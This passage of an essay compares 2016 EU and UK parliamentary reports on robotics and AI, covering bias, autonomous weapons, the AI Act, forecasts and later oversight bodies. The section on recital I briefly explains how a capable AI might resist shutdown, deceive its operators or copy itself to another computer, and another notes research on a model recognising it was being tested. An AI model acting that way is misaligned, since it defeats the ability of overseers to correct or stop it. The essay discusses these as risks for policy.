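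The committee said the EU's General Data Protection Regulation would create a "right to explanation" for automated decisions from 2018. Lawyers disputed for years whether it did. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that people can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data.

As an example of bias, the committee cited a Google photo app that had labelled pictures of black people as gorillas. A system that has learned mostly from photographs of white people will be worse at recognising others. The training data explains the app's error better than Coplin's claim that every algorithm contains the biases of the people who wrote it.

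Overall accuracy can hide the problem. A system that correctly labels 99% of 900 photographs of white people and 70% of 100 photographs of black people is still about 96% accurate overall, so testers have to measure each group separately. The committee did not recommend such tests, and Delvaux listed non-discrimination as a principle without saying how to check for it.

### Autonomous weapons

Lethal autonomous weapons can choose and attack targets without human intervention. The British Government said its weapons would always be under human control. Richard Moyes of Article 36, an organisation that campaigns against harm from weapons, wanted "meaningful human control" because he thought the Government's phrase was too vague.

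He explained the difference to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee with three cases. A person who picks out one object for a weapon to strike is clearly in control. A person who sends a weapon to strike any object of a certain type within a small area has less control. If the weapon can spend a long time searching a large area for many types of target, the commander can hardly predict where it will strike. A government could say that a human was in control in all three cases.

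In November 2015, the Government said that international humanitarian law was the right framework and that it was not convinced of the value of new rules. Moyes did not reject that law but worried about how it would apply. Commanders must judge whether each attack is proportionate, and if one "attack" can spread across several towns, a single judgement has to cover too much.

Tania Mathias, a member of the committee, suggested that autonomous weapons might reduce civilian deaths and deaths from friendly fire. Moyes agreed that computers could make weapons more accurate and said he would struggle to object to a weapon that switched itself off when it detected a red cross, but he objected to machines choosing the targets.

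AAAI and UKCRC suggested that Britain call for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons without meaningful human control. They thought formal verification would reduce the danger somewhat, but that proving a weapon could tell targets from non-targets would be immensely difficult. The committee set out the arguments but made no recommendation.

Delvaux's draft is about civilian robots. Its licence for users forbids them to modify a robot "to enable it to function as a weapon", but contains no rule for armies or arms manufacturers. She also wanted robotics to be covered by EU export controls on goods with both civilian and military uses.

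### The AI Act and research on transparency

Some of the duties in Delvaux's designers' licence have since become law. The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them, override their output and stop them safely. These systems must also keep automatic logs. Companies must separately make sure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. The Act does not cover systems exclusively for military use.

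The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review, an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. When the Commission proposed a delay, one of its main reasons was that the technical standards were not ready, so companies lacked agreed ways to show that their systems met the law.

Logs record what a system did, but not necessarily why. Interpretability researchers try to explain a system's behaviour by studying its internal workings. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind described his team's shift towards more practical work, which it could test on current models. He said one influence was research at the AI company Anthropic on whether its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised that it was being tested.

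## Long-term risk and the standing bodies proposed to deal with it

The safety duties in Delvaux's draft applied to robots that engineers could build in 2016 or expected to build soon. In one recital she looked much further ahead, to AI more capable than people. British MPs had heard evidence on the same subject a week before her draft appeared, but left most of it out of their report. Each committee also asked for a permanent body of experts, which could have dealt with the subject.

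### Recital I of the draft report

Delvaux wrote in recital I of her draft for the European Parliament that AI might surpass human intellectual capacity "within the space of a few decades". She added that if people had not prepared for this, they might be unable to control what they had created, and humanity might then no longer be in charge of its own destiny or able to ensure "the survival of the species".

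She hedged every step, gave no source, and didn't explain why a more intelligent machine would be harder to control. The usual explanation is that a machine pursuing almost any goal has a reason to resist shutdown, because it cannot reach the goal once it is off. A cleaning robot can do little to prevent shutdown, but a machine that plans better than its operators might deceive them or copy itself to another computer.

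The words "if not prepared for" imply that people could do something about the danger, but none of the operative paragraphs deals with it. In paragraph 25, Delvaux asked for a law on questions "foreseeable in the next 10-15 years", or until some time between 2026 and 2031. The Commission would propose an update "in due time" if developers became able to build robots with more autonomy than anyone could reasonably predict in 2016.

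Legislators can sensibly wait to revise liability rules. If the first accidents with a new kind of robot show that the insurance rules are wrong, a legislature can correct them, and the victims can still receive money. Waiting does not suit the danger in recital I, that people could lose control of AI, because updating the rules after that happened would be useless.

Other parts of Delvaux's draft relate to long-term risk but do not address it. Her footnote on Asimov includes his later "zeroth" law, under which a robot may not harm humanity, and her code of conduct makes engineers accountable for effects on "present and future generations". But the research programmes she requests in paragraph 4 are to include a way to check their results in the short term.

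### What the amendments changed

By January 2017, only the first of the three claims was left. Delvaux's amended report mentions a possibility that "in the long-term, AI could surpass human intellectual capacity", and stops there. The full European Parliament adopted the same sentence in February. Other passages on advanced AI had changed too:

| Subject | Draft, May 2016 | Texts of January and February 2017 |
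|---|---|---|
| AI surpassing human intellect | within a few decades | in the long term |
| Loss of control, human survival | at risk if people do not prepare | not mentioned |
| Human control of machines | kill switches, in a model licence | essential "at all times" |
| Research | short-term checks on results | long-term risks and opportunities |
| Update for more autonomous robots | requested | not mentioned |
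| European agency | the Commission should create one | the Commission should consider one |

Some members had wanted to go further and delete recital I. Parltrack lists that amendment under both Kallas and Marietje Schaake, a Dutch liberal. Another amendment listed there would have kept the warning but moved the danger to "some future point" and made it depend on whether people closely monitored AI. The final sentence looks like a compromise between deleting the recital and softening it.

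It is not a very good compromise, because merely stating that AI might one day be cleverer than people gives no reason to do anything in particular.

The committee apparently wanted less speculation of any kind, not just fewer alarming predictions. It also removed Delvaux's hope of "virtually unbounded prosperity" in the longer term and a passing reference to robots becoming self-aware.

The operative paragraphs, however, became stronger. Parltrack's *Activities of Dario TAMBURRANO related to 2015/2103(INL)* includes an amendment by Tamburrano, an Italian member of the Five Star Movement, calling it essential "to guarantee that humans have control over intelligent machines at all times". Parliament adopted this wording in paragraph 3 of the resolution. It also adopted his proposal that advanced robots carry a "black box" recording their actions and the logic behind them. In paragraph 7, it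 asked the Commission and member states to encourage research into long-term risks and to start a public dialogue as soon as possible.

Paragraph 3 is hard to apply because Parliament did not define control. A car that brakes before its driver has seen the danger is acting without human approval, but few people would want to ban it. Paragraph 7 is more useful, since researchers might find out what control requires. The resolution contains two requests that would have suited recital I, but it no longer contains the warning that explained why they mattered.

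The sentence on human intellect reappeared in April 2020 in an amendment to a draft opinion for Parliament's culture committee, listed in Parltrack's *7 Amendments of Laurence FARRENG related to 2020/2015(INI)*. It was again used to support a proposal, this time for safeguards "such as regular human control and verification", though regular checks by people are a weak safeguard against a system that can outwit them.

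### The hearing of 24 May 2016

Nicola Blackwood opened the first hearing of the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee by asking about the state of AI. Nick Jennings replied that narrow AI was already routine, while general AI was "an extremely long way away". Graham Stringer, a Labour member, later asked whether machines might get out of control as in the *Terminator* films. Jennings said that "no one in this room would be troubled by that during their lifetime", because nobody knew how to build such a machine.

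Rob Buckingham, director of a robotics centre at the UK Atomic Energy Authority, agreed that it was a long way off. He worried that science fiction would distract members from jobs and growth. Philip Nelson of Research Councils UK said the future was hard to predict, but he thought good regulation would prevent such scenarios.

Owen Cotton-Barratt told the committee that surveys of people working on AI had produced surprisingly similar answers about when AI would reach human level in almost all domains. On average, experts gave it an even chance of happening by some time between 2040 and 2050, and perhaps a 10% chance of happening in the 2020s. He warned that people who choose to work on AI may be optimistic about it, but said that they also know the technology better than outsiders.

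He advised legislators that it was too early to settle the long-term questions, but that rules made for the next few years should still work if AI improved radically, because rules tend to stay in force once they are made. For example, a rule that a person must check each of a system's decisions fails once the system makes more decisions than people can check. A rule that developers must show a system is safe before releasing it avoids this problem, but it requires a reliable way to show safety.

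Second, he advised starting safety research early. He would have called this premature for most technologies, because research is easier when there is something to test, but he made an exception for AI because its effects might be so extreme. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* showed a month later that the objection about testing was already weaker than he acknowledged.

Chris Green then asked how to achieve "value alignment" between machines and human moral codes. Cotton-Barratt called this the key question for many people concerned about AI's longer-term effects. He said people would want a powerful system's actions to serve their interests even if they could no longer understand and monitor everything it did. Researchers were only beginning to divide the problem into parts they could work on. At the end of the session he added that alignment might be easy or hard, that reasonable people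 disagreed about which, and that the Government should not assume it would be easy.

### What the Commons report left out

In its October report, the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee quoted Cotton-Barratt on AlphaGo, transparency, patient data, British expertise and who should help design the rules. It did not include the dates he gave, mention alignment, or repeat his advice to write rules that would still work after radical improvements in AI.

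The committee noted the disagreement about general AI, then quoted an article in which Stephen Hawking and three other scientists wrote that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction might be "our worst mistake ever". It later said that some of AI's more transformational effects "might still be decades away".

Readers therefore got the most dramatic statement on the subject without the figures that would have helped them judge it. On employment, the committee printed both an estimate that 35% of British jobs were at high risk of automation within 10 to 20 years and a witness's explanation of what the estimate ignored. It could have printed Cotton-Barratt's dates alongside Jennings's doubts in the same way.

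### Forecasts in 2016 and 2026

Cotton-Barratt did not name the surveys he referred to, but the figures match two from researchers at his institute. For *Machine Intelligence Survey* (2011), Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom questioned 35 people at a conference in Oxford. The respondents' median estimates were a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2028 and a 50% chance by 2050.

In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Vincent Müller and Bostrom reported a larger survey from 2012 and 2013. They asked when machines would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median dates were 2022 for a 10% chance and 2040 for a 50% chance. Among respondents chosen from the 100 most cited AI researchers, they were 2024 and 2050. Respondents also put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome for humanity at about one in three.

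These surveys are fairly weak evidence. Fewer than a third of the people whom Müller and Bostrom invited replied, and many had attended conferences on general AI or the philosophy of AI. Answers also depend heavily on how the question is framed. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 352 researchers in the spring of 2016 for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). The researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people within 45 years. When the question was about the automation of every occupation, which sounds much the same, they gave the same chance for about 120 years.

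Ten years later, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) that AI had a 35–65% chance of beating top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. This is a harder test than matching a typical worker in most professions, so the difference from the 2016 dates is larger than it looks. The estimate comes from a handful of people and rests mainly on a judgement about how much AI is already speeding up research at one company.

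Even so, Jennings's assurance about the lifetimes of the people in the room now looks far too confident. Delvaux's "few decades" looks more accurate than the "long-term" that replaced it. If the AI Futures Project is even roughly right, the danger in recital I falls within the 10 to 15 years Delvaux wanted her law to cover, rather than the later period she left to an update.

Legislators could not have known this in 2016, but they could have acted on Cotton-Barratt's evidence without expecting such a large change soon. A 10% chance of it within about a decade would have justified some preparation, and the research he asked for was cheap.

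### The European agency and the British commission

In paragraphs 8 and 9 of her draft for the European Parliament, Delvaux asked for a European agency for robotics and AI. Regulators and outside experts would monitor uses of robots across industries, identify good practice, recommend rules and report to Parliament every year. The agency would also run the register of advanced robots. She wanted the agency to have "a proper budget", although in paragraph 37 she wrote that the requested legislation would have no financial implications.

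The amended text still calls for the agency to have a proper budget, but the Commission need only consider the agency itself. In either version, the agency would have dealt mainly with robots in use. Its tasks would have allowed it to study more advanced AI but not required it to.

The British proposal was broader in this respect. In paragraph 73 of its report, the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee recommended a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence at the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science. The commission would examine "recent and potential developments", establish principles, and advise the Government on any regulation needed to set "limits to its progression". Its members would include scientists, engineers, lawyers, philosophers and social scientists, along with people from industry, campaign groups and the public.

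The phrase about limits is the committee's boldest on long-term risk, because it allows that some AI perhaps should not go ahead. The committee did not describe what a limit might be, and it gave the commission no powers.

The idea came partly from joint evidence by the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge and two other organisations. They suggested a "Warnock-style" commission. The philosopher Mary Warnock chaired a government inquiry into fertility treatment and embryo research from 1982 to 1984, a few years after the first IVF baby was born. Her committee recommended a licensing authority and a ban on keeping embryos for research beyond 14 days. Parliament put both into law in 1990.

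Jennings also praised this model at the hearing, contrasting it with genetically modified crops, where he thought public engagement had come too late. But Warnock's success depended partly on having something definite to regulate. Doctors were already practising IVF, and the 14-day limit was easy to apply. A commission on general AI would have had to look for a comparable limit for a technology that did not exist yet.

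Some witnesses opposed early regulation. TechUK, which represents technology companies, warned that it might stifle innovation and make Britain lose its lead. Buckingham, speaking about driverless cars, wanted to test them openly first and regulate once people knew more about the problems. Jennings argued for regulating applications rather than techniques, because the same technique might steer a car or recognise speech, and those uses carry very different risks.

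These arguments work well for cars and speech recognition but less well for general AI, which would have no single application and might be dangerous during testing, before anyone had put it to use. The committee decided that it was too soon for rules covering the whole sector but that careful scrutiny should begin at once, which was reasonable provided that the scrutiny took place.

The British Government replied to the report in January 2017 but did not set up the proposed commission, and the European Commission did not create the proposed agency.

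### A comparison with the American report

The White House published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* on the same day as the Commons committee's report. Of the three reports, it was the most dismissive on this subject, concluding that long-term concerns about superintelligent AI "should have little impact on current policy".

Corinne Cath and colleagues, in *Artificial Intelligence and the 'Good Society'* (2017), compared the American, European and British reports on three points:

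- how each described a good society that uses AI
- what roles it gave to government, companies and researchers
- where its recommendations needed improvement

"Artificial Intelligence and the 'Good Society': the US, EU, and UK approach" found that the 2016 reports dealt adequately with various ethical, social and economic topics, but that none offered an overall political vision or a long-term strategy. It proposed an international council on AI and data ethics, independent of governments and companies, and argued that policy should start from human dignity.

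Their verdict is fair, but "long-term" in their article mainly means planning for the kind of society people want. They did not rank the reports by how well each prepared for a loss of control. Delvaux stated that danger most clearly and the Commons committee proposed the more suitable body, but neither connected the two.

### The bodies that governments built later

In November 2017, the British Government announced a Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which started work the following year. It advised on ethics and regulation, as the proposed commission would have, but it was part of a government department and concentrated on current uses of data. Its first major reviews covered online targeting and biased algorithms. The Government closed the centre's advisory board in 2023 and renamed the centre in 2024.

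The AI Safety Institute, which the Government founded in November 2023 and renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025, is closer to what Cotton-Barratt wanted. It employs technical staff to test the most advanced models, sometimes before release, and to study whether people can keep control of them. In July 2025, nine years after Green's question, it launched a fund of about £15 million for alignment research. The institute has no power to stop a company from releasing a model.

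The EU followed in 2024 with the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission rather than a separate agency. It supervises general-purpose AI models under the AI Act. The Commission's original 2021 proposal for the Act focused on particular uses of AI, much as Jennings had recommended. Lawmakers added duties for general-purpose models during the negotiations, and a recital of the final law mentions "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent".

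This time the operative articles give effect to the recital. They require developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, and a code of practice published in July 2025 sets out how. The code requires companies always to consider four risks, including loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. A company may decline to sign the code, as Meta did, but it must then show in another way that it meets the Act's requirements.
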